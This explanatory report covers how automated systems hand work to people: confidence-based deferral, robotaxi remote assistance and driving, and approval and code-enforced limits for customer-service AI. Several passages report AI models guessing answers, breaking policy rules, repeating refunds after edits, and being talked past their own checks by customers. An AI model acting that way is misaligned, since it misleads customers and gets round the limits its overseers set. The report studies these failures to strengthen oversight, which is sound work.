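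Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 refund claims right. If its confidence scores rank the claims well, the 700 it is most confident about might contain only 14 errors, while the other 300 contain 86. The airline can then let the AI handle those 700 with an error rate of 2%. If the ranking is no better than random, the top 700 will contain about 70 errors, and the rate will still be 10%. Selective prediction needs only the ranking to be right, so it still works if the AI's confidence is seven percentage points too high on every claim, provided that someone sets the cutoff by counting actual errors.

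A cutoff based only on the system's confidence doesn't account for how accurate the person is. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in 2018, trains the system on records of people's answers as well as its own, so that it learns which cases people handle better. For example, an airline's AI might be wrong on 6% of claims about obscure fare classes and 6% of claims about medical emergencies, while service workers are wrong on 9% of the fare-class claims and 1% of the medical ones. Selective prediction would treat the two groups alike, while learning to defer would keep the fare-class claims with the AI and send the medical ones to a worker. Sending a medical claim to a worker pays for itself when more than $80 is at stake. However, the airline needs records of both the workers' answers and the correct ones, and these records become outdated as staff and policies change.

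Conformal methods produce a list of possible answers that is guaranteed to include the correct one at a chosen rate. The airline collects 1,000 past claims with known outcomes and has the AI score every possible outcome for each, such as a full refund, a voucher or nothing. It then finds the highest cutoff that the correct outcome reached in at least 951 of the claims, slightly more than 95% to allow for the limited sample. For a new claim, the software lists every outcome that reaches the cutoff. If the list has exactly one outcome, the AI goes ahead. Otherwise it asks for help. The list will contain the correct outcome at least 95% of the time, even if the AI's scores are badly calibrated. In 2023 Ren and colleagues used this method for robots that follow spoken instructions. A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave would ask which one if it saw two.

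That guarantee covers all the claims together, so the error rate can be higher among those the AI handles alone. If it handles only half of them alone, all of the misses could fall in that half, and it would be wrong on up to 10% of those claims. The guarantee also assumes that new claims resemble the past 1,000, which may not be true when a fire alarm empties the security hall and hundreds of people miss their flights. The method is therefore least dependable in unforeseen conditions, where help matters most. Selective prediction and learning to defer have the same weakness, although they don't come with a percentage that could mislead people.

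More recent work looks at when to ask for help, as well as whether to ask. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a model that estimates its chance of success while it is still writing and can stop partway to hand the task to a stronger model. The timing would also matter for service AI that hands tasks to people. When an AI is rebooking a passenger, a worker can do much more for her before it cancels her old ticket than after it has cancelled the ticket and found that the new flight is full.

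### How often current models guess

Any trigger that relies on a model's own uncertainty fails if the model makes up an answer when it doesn't have one. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of difficult factual questions that the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to measure how often this happens. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and business. The firm's "hallucination rate", which is more exactly a guessing rate, is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 15 wrong and declines 15, its rate is 50%.

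The rates for leading models differ by a factor of almost 15. The OpenAI figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026). "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Company | Effort | Guessing rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
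| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

These rates are not shares of all questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that the most accurate model on the test, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra scores lower, so it gave wrong answers to at least 12% of all questions. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%. The effort setting may also matter, since Gemini 4 Carbon guesses on only 4% at medium effort.

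In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. The newer Astra's rate is higher, at 59%, but the two Astra figures aren't strictly comparable because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test in October.

Models guess partly because of how developers test them, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). If a test gives a point for a right answer and takes nothing off for a wrong one, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The firm's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Even that threshold is far too low for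 the $200 refund, where the AI should act alone only if it is at least 96% likely to be right.

A service AI is usually given the refund policy, so it should have to guess less often than a model answering from memory. The tendency shown in the test could still appear wherever the policy has a gap. An airline could check this by deleting a rule from the policy text and counting how often the AI invents a replacement.

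### Fixed limits, the model's judgment and the customer's mood

A dollar limit is based only on the size of a case. For a $600 refund on a flight that the airline canceled, the policy is plain and the AI might be wrong only 0.5% of the time. Acting alone would then cost $3 on average, and asking a worker would cost $16. For a $300 claim on which two policies seem to conflict, the AI might be wrong 15% of the time, so acting alone would cost $45 on average and asking would cost $10. The $500 limit sends the first case to a worker and leaves the second to the AI, although the reverse would cost less in both cases.

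The model could judge both cases correctly if it were well calibrated. But the customer is talking to the same model that decides whether to ask for help. A passenger who insists that a supervisor has already approved her refund may change the model's answer and also its confidence in that answer. A refund limit enforced by ordinary software applies whatever she writes, but it has to count the total refunded on each booking. Otherwise, three refunds of $200 can each fall below the limit while their total exceeds it.

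It is probably best to keep the limit and let the model's judgment add requests for help below it, but never skip one above it. In the example, this wastes $13 on every straightforward $600 refund, a modest cost for protection when someone has talked the AI into a mistake. An airline that finds the cost too high can raise the limit for canceled flights alone.

Sentiment detection software scores a customer's messages for anger or frustration. Anger is weak evidence of an error, and its absence is no evidence that the answer was right. A passenger may be furious about a correct answer, or may thank the AI for a voucher when she was owed cash. Anger can still be a good reason to bring in a person, since a customer feeling ignored is a problem in itself, but the signal appears only after the conversation has gone badly. Alibaba's monitoring algorithm has separate triggers for technical and emotional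 trouble, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, found that the emotional triggers often fired after frustration had already built up.

### How past answers reduce later requests

The system can learn from every answer a person gives. When a Motional assistant approves a way around a double-parked van, the company can save the plan with the car's sensor data and train the software on both. Motional's letter describes these reviewed plans as potential training data, meant to reduce the need for help across the fleet. In customer service, once a worker has confirmed that a crew strike counts as the airline's fault, somebody can simply add that to the policy text so the AI need not ask again.

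In this kind of learning, the company collects human answers only for the cases in which the system asked for help, so the system's confident mistakes never enter the training data. An airline can reduce this problem by sending workers a random sample of the conversations in which the AI didn't ask, which would also supply the error rates used in the rule for asking. The system can also learn people's mistakes, and one wrong approval used as a training example may affect many cars.

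At Motional, the share of remote interactions involving unusual static obstacles, such as a parked truck the car has to get around, fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by March 2026. The company credits better lane changes and other avoidance skills, but it doesn't say how much of the improvement came from learning from its remote assistants' answers.

However, Motional gives only shares, without totals, so the number of interactions could have fallen or risen. Suppose it had 1,000 interactions in some period of 2022, 900 about static obstacles and 100 about everything else. If the other interactions stayed at 100, a 6% share today would mean about 6 involving obstacles and 106 in all. If the others grew to 9,400, the same share would mean 600 involving obstacles and 10,000 in all, ten times as many as before. If the total grew to 20,000, even the obstacle cases would have risen, from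 900 to 1,200.

The shares show that obstacle cases became about 140 times rarer relative to all other interactions, falling from nine for each interaction of another kind to about one for every sixteen. Motional probably made real progress on obstacles, given the size of this change and the fact that it names the skills that improved. Determining whether its cars need less help overall would require the number of requests per mile in both years.

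Waymo claims this kind of improvement in its letter, saying that better software has "materially reduced" the rate of requests per mile, but it gives no figures. The California filings provide only a partial check, because they count stops and would miss a request that a moving car resolved on its own. The total number of requests can also rise while the rate falls. Waymo's fleet grew by about half between February and November, so if each car drives as much as before, requests per mile would have to fall by a third to keep the total level.

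## What remote staff can do for a driverless vehicle

When a request reaches a person, they have to make sense of a street they may never have visited. At most companies, they then send the car a short answer or a suggested path. Tesla's staff can also steer the car.

### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains the process with the example of a car that reaches a construction site where cones in an unusual pattern may close a lane or only shift it. The car sends remote staff a question about which lane the cones close, and slows down or stops if it can't safely continue.

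Waymo's system sends the question to an available assistant who is certified for that type of request. The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. A cone that appears in the video but not in the 3D picture may explain why the car needs help. The assistant can also rewind the video, for instance to see whether a worker moved a cone a few seconds earlier.

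While it waits for an answer from remote staff, the car keeps looking for a way forward. If a van ahead drives through and shows which lane is open, the car can continue without the answer. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, most requests end with the car continuing before it gets an answer.

A remote assistant can mark a lane as closed. If the left lane is marked closed, the planning software finds a path through the right lane, and the car checks that path against its latest sensor readings as it moves. In harder cases, the assistant can request a particular lane or propose a whole path. Waymo's cars normally stay off private driveways, but on a narrow, blocked street an assistant can suggest using one to make room for a truck.

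The car can also wait before following a suggestion, or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, an assistant suggests a route and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that route. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space and accepts a suggestion to rejoin the road. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the assistant then returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car. If advice doesn't get the car moving, Waymo may send someone to drive it away.

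Sometimes a person at the scene acts before remote staff do. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that after a shooting in Austin, a police officer, rather than Waymo's remote staff, got into one of the company's cars and drove it out of the way.

### How far the car can check the answer

All seven companies that answered Markey say their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. This is easier when the vehicle can check the advice itself. If a suggested path leads into a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. But if the car requests help because its cameras can't show whether a traffic light is red, it has little to check the answer against. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, says a reported Waymo mishap involved this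 kind of information, and Markey's office cites a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave a wrong answer.

The check can also fail for obstacles. Suppose the software detects an object in the road, and an assistant tells it the area is drivable because the object is only a flattened box. To proceed, the system has to disregard the object, and Shi and colleagues warn that this can compromise its ability to avoid a collision there. They argue that the assistant must keep watching the vehicle whenever advice takes it outside its operating conditions. Waymo's assistants return to the pool once the car proceeds, which is consistent with this rule only if their advice never takes a car outside those conditions.

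### From a yes to a steering wheel

The smallest job for remote staff is to check something, such as whether the last passenger has left or the seats are clean. They have more influence when they approve a plan. In a crowded pickup area, for example, a Motional assistant can approve the car's plan or propose two lane changes to get around a blockage. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, shows its staff what the car detects and its next planned move, and they can suggest a different path.

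According to Tesla's letter, its staff can also send the car direct commands to move a short way forward or back, unlock its doors, restart its systems or change its destination. If nothing else works, they can take over the steering and speed, but the software must first grant them access and then limits the car to 10 mph. The letter states in one place that the car must be moving at 2 mph or less before they can take over, and in another that it must be stationary.

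Waymo has built a narrower tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee in the United States can have the car move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Covering 10 m takes about 11 seconds, which is a long time on a freeway but much quicker than waiting for a tow truck. According to Waymo's letter, nobody had used the tool outside training as of February 2026.

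For Shi and colleagues, whether this counts as remote driving depends on where the person's input enters the vehicle's system. The person is assisting if the input goes to the sensing or planning stage, because the software still works out how to move, and driving if it goes straight to the steering, accelerator or brakes. The equipment doesn't affect the classification, so turning a steering wheel to show that an object needs avoiding would still be assistance if the software treated the movement only as information about the object. Waymo doesn't say in its letter which stage receives the 2-mph command.

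Koopman argues that someone who tells the car what color a traffic light is has done part of the driving, and that this is consistent with Waymo's description of the car as "in charge" of driving. He suggests that a Waymo could be described as dropping to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it gets help. That label fits poorly, because a Level 2 driver watches the road and takes over instantly, and Waymo's assistants can do neither. But he is right on his main point, that the safety of a robotaxi service depends on the car and the assistant together, because a wrong answer about a red light could cause a crash whatever the assistant is called.

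### When the person drives

Full remote driving requires much more equipment. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes deployments in which the remote driver has a 360-degree camera view, a steering wheel, pedals and a headset that plays the sounds around the car. Vay in Berlin and Roboauto sell such systems for cars and trucks. Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide use remote driving for their robotaxis in China, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

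Some remote-driving systems use shared control, in which the vehicle's software checks each steering or pedal input from the remote driver and overrides it if, for example, it would cause a collision. This reverses the roles in remote assistance, where the software does the driving.

Tesla's crash reports show how remote driving can go wrong even at low speed. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three cases:

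| Date | What happened | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | The car wouldn't proceed. A remote operator took over, turned left, mounted a curb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | A safety monitor asked for help with navigation. A remote operator took over and hit a construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | A remote operator was getting the car out of a dead-end street and hit a tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

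The first two crashes happened in Austin with a safety monitor but no passengers in the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In the Houston crash, nobody was hurt and the car did not need a tow.

Crash reports leave out the times a remote operator freed a car without hitting anything, so it is unsurprising that Electrek found every remote intervention in Tesla's reports ended in a collision. Tesla doesn't publish how often its staff take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. But its robotaxi fleet is small, with about 26 active cars across Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to Electrek. Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for rare cases, and if it really is rare, three crashes in less than a year is a poor record.

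All three cars hit stationary objects, which suggests that the operators struggled more to see or judge what was around the car than to react in time. Tesla described the stump as hidden. Someone in the driver's seat might have missed it too, but could have got out to look before driving onto the grass.

### What a delay does

Latency is the delay between sending data over a link and receiving it. The car keeps moving while a picture is on its way to the remote driver. During a delay of 300 milliseconds, it travels 1.3 m at 10 mph (4.5 m/s) and 4 m, nearly the length of a car, at 30 mph (13.4 m/s). At 2 mph, the speed of the Houston crash, it would have traveled only 27 cm, so delay probably had little to do with hitting the stump.

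A remote driver faces a delay in both directions, first in receiving information from the car and then in sending a command back. Motional's link takes 300 milliseconds to carry information from the car and 80 milliseconds to return an instruction. The first step probably takes longer because video contains far more data than a command. Nobody drives Motional's cars remotely, but if someone did, a car at 30 mph would travel 5 m during the round trip. If the driver took a second to react, the car would travel another 13 m before it began to brake.

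May Mobility's messages generally take 100 to 140 milliseconds to arrive, but can take up to 500. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds is enough to make remote driving dangerous. The office also says that nobody has established a comparable figure for remote assistance.

Advice is much less sensitive to delay, mainly because the car can stop and wait for it. A closed left lane will almost certainly still be closed half a second later. The network also accounts for little of the total time. If an assistant needs five seconds to look at the video and answer, an extra 100 milliseconds in each direction makes the exchange 4% longer.

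A remote assistant's answer can go out of date when it concerns something that changes, such as a traffic light or an officer's hand signal. The seconds the assistant spends deciding then matter more than the milliseconds of network delay. May Mobility's system sensibly blocks expired commands, but it can't block an answer that was already out of date when the assistant sent it, unless the car checks how old the image the assistant used was.

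### Which conditions suit advice and which suit driving

Most robotaxi companies seem to have chosen remote assistance because it is simpler to build. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that the choice between remote assistance and remote driving should depend on where the vehicle drives and what it can't handle there. They worked through the conditions a driverless truck would meet between freight depots, mostly on highways. They make an engineering argument and ran no experiment, and Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving.

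| Condition | Better choice | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miles of road with missing lane markings | Remote driving | An assistant can resolve one spot at a time, while a driver can just keep going |
| Construction sites and crash scenes | Remote driving | A driver can take over before the truck has to stop |
| Toll and weigh stations | Assistance | The truck is stopped, and someone only has to understand what the staff want |
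| Sudden moves by other road users | Neither | There is no time for a handover |
| Snow over a traffic light or lane markings | Remote driving | A person can interpret the scene continuously |
| A storm forecast on the route | Assistance | The task is to choose another route |
| Patchy mobile coverage | Assistance | A late answer does less harm than a late steering command |

A truck does not always have to stop before an assistant can help, though the case for remote driving at construction sites depends on that assumption. Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they get help, but Waymo's may request help even when they could confidently proceed. Vehicles that request help earlier have to stop and wait in traffic less often. Aurora, which runs the kind of truck that Hans and Walter had in mind, has chosen to provide only remote advice and built its trucks so that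 nobody can steer them remotely.

Bad weather limits both kinds of help, since remote staff usually see only what the vehicle's sensors and cameras show them. A person has the advantage over the vehicle's software when enough of the scene is still visible. For example, someone who sees tire tracks in the snow and a row of parked cars can work out roughly where the lane is without visible markings.

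In thick fog, a remote driver would have to go slower than the car driving itself. If the car can see 18 m ahead, it can stop in time from about 27 mph. With the same brakes, a person in the driver's seat who needs a full second to react could stop in time from about 22 mph. A remote driver, delayed another half second by the data link, could stop in time only from about 18 mph. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the same remote driver would need a little over 8 m to stop, so the limit leaves a reasonable margin even in fog this thick.

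Losing the connection is a harder problem when a remote operator is already guiding the vehicle. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that reaches a construction site outside its operating conditions and calls a remote operator to guide it through. If the connection drops among the workers and barriers, the vehicle has to rely on an automated driving system that was not designed to work there and may not even be able to stop safely. Waymo, Motional and Nuro all say their cars will stop or pull over by themselves if they lose the connection, but that backup is reliable only where the driving system is.

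Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without the operator, using a separate system built for that purpose if necessary. Safety would then not depend on a mobile network, which no vehicle company controls. Until someone built that system, however, remote operation would not be allowed in some of the places where an operator would be most useful.

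### How seven companies do it

The table below combines the companies' letters with the figures they later gave Markey's office. Delays are in milliseconds, one way.

| Company | What staff can do | Where they work | Driver's license | Shift | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora (trucks) | Advise | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | 12 hours | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest plans | Michigan | US | 7 hours 45 minutes | 100–140, at worst 500 |
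| Motional | Approve or suggest plans | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions | Not stated | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Advise | United States | US | Not stated | 200 |
| Tesla | Advise, send commands, drive at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | US, held for 3 years | Typically 7.5 hours of active work | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Advise, suggest paths; has an unused 2-mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | US or Philippine | About 9 hours | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
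| Zoox | Advise, suggest paths | United States | US | Not stated | At worst 333 |

Tesla's delay matters most because it is the only one of the seven companies whose remote staff drive its cars, but it gave Markey no figure for that delay. Tesla wrote that its system checks the connection's quality before accepting a command, but did not specify the quality required. Motional's long delay in signals from the car matters less because its staff only advise and its cars typically have a person aboard supervising.

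The companies train their staff differently. Motional's program takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. May Mobility starts trainees in simulation, then moves them to live vehicles on private roads and finally to supervised work on public roads. Waymo uses recordings of real events to certify people separately for each type of request, and everyone must recertify every six months. An assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses the certification and has to retrain. Tesla looks for people with experience in ride-hailing driving or similar jobs, which makes sense because the role can involve driving.

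Working hours vary even more. Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days in a row. At May Mobility, a shift includes just under seven hours of active work, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo lets assistants log out whenever they feel tired, and its system reassigns their tasks. None of the letters includes error rates by hour of the shift, which would show whether 12 hours is too long.

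In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's program and spent several days at one of its centers. It found that Waymo's practices followed the industry's guide to remote assistance and counted as assistance, not remote driving. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo does what it says. However, the industry wrote the guide itself, with Aurora leading the work on definitions, and the audit doesn't show how often the assistants are right.

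### The dispute over staff in the Philippines

About half of Waymo's assistants work in two cities in the Philippines. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that the company had staff there. None of the other six companies uses overseas staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has since asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance and is working on legislation.

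One of his objections is that distance slows communication. Waymo replies that the route through the network matters much more than the distance on a map, and that its American centers have the same latency although they are over 1,000 miles apart. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so 1,000 miles adds only about 8 milliseconds, which is consistent with Waymo's claim about its American centers. But some of the staff in the Philippines are 8,500 miles away. That distance adds at least 68 milliseconds, which is most of the 100-millisecond difference between Waymo's two figures. Even so, the delay is a weak reason to object when a question takes seconds to answer.

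The argument about licenses is stronger. Waymo requires its assistants in the Philippines to hold a Philippine driver's license, but Markey's office argues that this can't replace an exam on American traffic law. An assistant who doesn't know when cars must stop for a school bus could give a wrong answer that the car can't check. Waymo says it trains these assistants on local road rules and requires good English, a clean driving record and regular drug tests.

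An American license isn't strong evidence that someone knows the local traffic rules either. Rules differ by state, and a person who passed the test in Michigan 20 years ago may be advising a car in California. Motional employs a few people who can't get a license because of a physical disability, which makes sense if the job requires knowing the rules but not handling a car. A test on the rules of the cities where the cars drive would address Markey's concern more directly, and Waymo could give the same test to staff in Arizona and the Philippines.

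Markey's office also warns that foreign centers may not be subject to American cybersecurity and data-protection rules. Waymo says that it encrypts the connection, allows only company devices and restricts each account to the tasks its holder is certified for. It also keeps the most complex work, such as handling collisions and dealing with the police, in the United States. An intruder's influence is limited because the car can reject advice, but an intruder could probably still strand cars by giving them useless answers. A stolen account would be more dangerous at a company that allows remote driving, wherever its staff work.

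Waymo defends the mix of local and international staff as a way to run a service around the clock and around the world. Time zones probably help, since 3 a.m. in San Francisco is early evening in the Philippines, and someone working then is likely to be more alert than someone on an American night shift. Wages there are presumably lower too, though the letter doesn't mention them.

Waymo already measures how often each assistant is correct and how long they take, so it could settle much of this argument by publishing error rates for Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines on the same types of request. In its letter, Waymo instead treats detailed incident records as trade secrets.

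California's Senate Bill 1246, signed on September 30, 2026, sets location and license requirements for remote drivers but not for remote assistants (GovBuddy, *SB 1246*, 2026). An earlier version would have required both to hold a California license. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the two jobs are vastly different and called the license requirement arbitrary. The signed law's opening findings still say that anyone "providing remote input" must be in the United States because of latency, but the rules that follow require this only of remote drivers. When the law takes effect in July 2028, anyone remotely driving a car in California will have to be in the United States, while Waymo's assistants in the Philippines can continue to help its cars.

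## How staff approve, supervise and take over customer-service conversations

A service worker is usually better placed to help than a remote assistant. Workers can use the same tools as the service AI, often with more authority, and a disputed bill rarely gets worse in the minutes they spend reading about it. What an airline has to decide is where in the conversation to put them. It can combine any of these arrangements:

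| Arrangement | What the worker sees | What the worker does | Where it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting | A new case with a label | Handles it from the start | The first message is too vague to sort |
| AI drafts | The chat and a suggested reply | Sends, edits or ignores the draft | The worker sends a wrong draft |
| Approval | One proposed action and the reasons for it | Approves, edits or refuses it | The error is in the AI's words and involves no action |
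| Live supervision | Several chats at once | Steps in when one goes wrong | The bad message has already gone out |
| Takeover | A conversation already under way | Replaces the AI | The worker doesn't know what the AI promised |
| Sample review | Finished chats | Corrects the policy text and contacts customers | Rare errors miss the sample |

Suppose an airline charges a passenger $400 for changing a flight. She says the change should have been free because the airline had already moved that flight by five hours.

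### Sorting cases before the AI replies

Sorting software reads the first message and the customer's record, then sends the case to the AI or to a worker. An airline might send every case involving an injury or a lawyer's letter straight to a person. Salesforce's *The Art of the Handoff* describes a voice AI that only finds out what callers want and routes them to a person.

A customer's first message often doesn't show what they need. A passenger who writes "What is this $400?" could be asking about a fee, a fare or a stolen card. Keywords help, but a rule that sends every message containing "charge" to the billing team will also send it people who want to charge a phone. The software can sort messages more accurately if it also reads the booking and runs again once the customer has explained more.

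Sorting cases between the AI and staff needs to be strict only for the few subjects the AI should never handle, because any other case sent to the AI by mistake can still reach a worker later.

### Drafts that a worker sends

The airline could have a worker answer the passenger while the AI suggests replies. Two large studies measured the effects of giving workers such suggestions.

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in January and February 2024. Alibaba took 5,940 workers with less than a year in the job and randomly gave about half of them an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 workers at an American business-software company as the company introduced suggestions from a system built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

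| | Alibaba, 2024 | US software company, 2020–21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical chat | 8 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Speed | Chats 1.1% shorter | 15% more problems resolved per hour |
| Average quality | Ratings up slightly, repeat contacts unchanged | No significant change |
| Weakest fifth of workers | Ratings up 0.81 points out of 5 | 36% more problems resolved per hour |
| Best fifth of workers | Ratings down 0.28 points, repeat contacts up 0.9 percentage points | No significant gain in speed, slightly lower quality |

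The effects at Alibaba are small partly because workers used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues also point out that the assistant gave workers no new powers. It could help a worker write a better reply, but it didn't authorize the worker to waive a $400 charge, for example. This may be why customers liked the service more but came back with the same problem just as often.

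Both studies found that suggestions helped the weakest workers most and made the best ones slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think suggestions may distract strong workers or lead them to send an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. At Alibaba, the best workers seem to have used the assistant to handle more chats at once. When they used it, they spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly, and more customers came back within ten minutes. An airline could reasonably give drafts to new staff first and monitor the effect on its best staff.

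Oversight depends most on whether workers catch the bad drafts. The Alibaba data allow a rough test, because the researchers could compare the problem the AI diagnosed with the one the worker recorded at the end. Among the lowest-rated workers, usage was 40.4% when the two matched and 37.0% when they didn't. Among the highest-rated, it was 19.7% and 15.5%. Ni and colleagues describe this as selective use, but the gaps are small given that workers were supposed to filter out mistakes. A mismatch isn't always an error, and a worker may have corrected the draft before sending it. Even so, having a worker approve each draft looks like a weaker check than one might assume. Newer models write better drafts, so workers have fewer mistakes to catch but also less reason to read carefully.

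### Holding an action until someone approves it

Suppose the AI handles the passenger's case itself. It confirms her identity, finds the charge and requests a $400 refund. The airline already refunded $150 on the same booking last month, so a worker must approve this refund because it would bring the total to $550, above the airline's $500 limit.

LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop*, the documentation for a widely available toolkit, explains how software does this:

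1. Before the refund tool runs, ordinary software compares the model's request with a list of tools and conditions. A condition can depend on details such as the amount.
2. If the request needs review, the software holds it and saves the state of the conversation. With permanent storage, the request survives even if a server restarts while it waits.
3. A worker approves the request, edits it, or refuses it and gives a reason.
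4. The software runs the approved or edited request, or drops the refused one, and passes the result back to the model.

Besides the amount and two buttons, the worker's screen should show the passenger's claim, the record of the airline moving the flight, the rule the AI relied on and a breakdown of the charge. The breakdown shows that $280 was the change fee, which the airline owes her, and $120 was for an extra-legroom seat she chose herself, so the worker changes the refund to $280.

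If staff cut a model's proposed refund from $400 to $280, the model may then try to refund the missing $120. LangChain warns that significant edits can lead a model to run a tool several times. By default, its software adds a note to the result so that the model has a record of the change.

Some other pitfalls are worse because they cause errors even when the worker does everything right. LangChain's software tests the condition for review again when the conversation resumes. Suppose the worker refuses the refund, but the earlier $150 payment has since bounced and dropped out of the total. The total is now $400, so the refund no longer meets the condition for review and goes through despite the refusal. The airline can prevent this by saving the total when the hold begins and testing that figure both times.

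A refund can also go out twice. If a worker answers several held requests together and one answer is invalid, the software may process the others but still list them as pending. If the worker then answers them again, the software processes them again. A payment system that rejects a second refund with the same reference number would prevent this.

Besides approving, editing and refusing, workers have a fourth option, meant for tools that exist only to ask a person something. The worker types an answer, and the model receives it as the tool's successful result. If a worker uses this option to type "no" to a refund, the model may therefore tell the passenger that her money is on its way.

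### Why limits belong in code

An airline with thousands of refunds a day can't rely on just writing "never refund more than $500 without approval" in the AI's instructions. That would be much simpler, but models follow such instructions only most of the time.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often a small model, Gemma 4 26B, broke the rules in its instructions on the τ²-bench airline tasks. Of its 353 actions that changed a booking or an account, 234 (66.3%) broke at least one rule. On a looser reading of the rule about getting the customer's confirmation, the figure was 36.8%. The researchers then turned the written policy into checks in ordinary code that could block an action before it ran. With the checks on, 3 of 116 actions (2.6%) broke a rule. The number of compliant actions fell only from 119 to 113, so the checks mostly removed rule-breaking ones. On the shop tasks,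 the share of rule-breaking actions fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

These checks use only facts from the company's records and the customer's messages. If the AI tells a passenger that it has verified her identity, that doesn't count as verification.

Code applies a badly written rule as strictly as a good one. Yu and colleagues had a language model draft each rule. It turned "Authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had proved her identity, including the tools that look up her identity, so no conversation could get past it. Another rule required the customer's approval just to check a flight's status. The researchers' software had to repair or reject 37% of the airline rules for faults of this kind. They also replayed old conversations against the finished rules to see which legitimate actions the rules would have blocked. Any company could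 do the same with its own records.

Larger models also need outside checks, although the results depend a good deal on what information the checks use. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compared three setups on the airline tasks. In the first, the model had only its instructions. In the second, code inspected each request to change something. In the third, another copy of the model read the whole conversation before allowing the change. Each setup's score is the share of tasks completed correctly in all four attempts.

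| Model | Instructions only | With checks in code | With a second model checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The code made all three models better at refusing what the policy forbids, but it also blocked changes that customers were entitled to. On tasks that required a change, Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 50% to 19%. The code had access only to the request, while about two-thirds of the airline's requirements concern the conversation, such as whether the customer said yes after seeing a summary.

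Checks in code did better in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), where they could also use the conversation history. Averaged over three models, the share of airline tasks completed in all four attempts rose from 58% to 67%, and the share of shop tasks from 72% to 75%. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 34% to 62%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 76% to 68%.

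The $500 limit should be enforced in code, where no argument from a customer can change it. This is easy because the amount is in the request and the earlier refunds are in the booking record. It is harder for code to establish from the passenger's messages whether she agreed to a new flight. A second model can judge this, or the airline can show her a "Confirm" button that records her agreement in a form code can read. All the models in these tests have newer successors, which probably follow instructions better, but the checks Palumbo and colleagues built typically took less than a millisecond, so leaving them out would save little time.

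### The login policy that Cursor's AI invented

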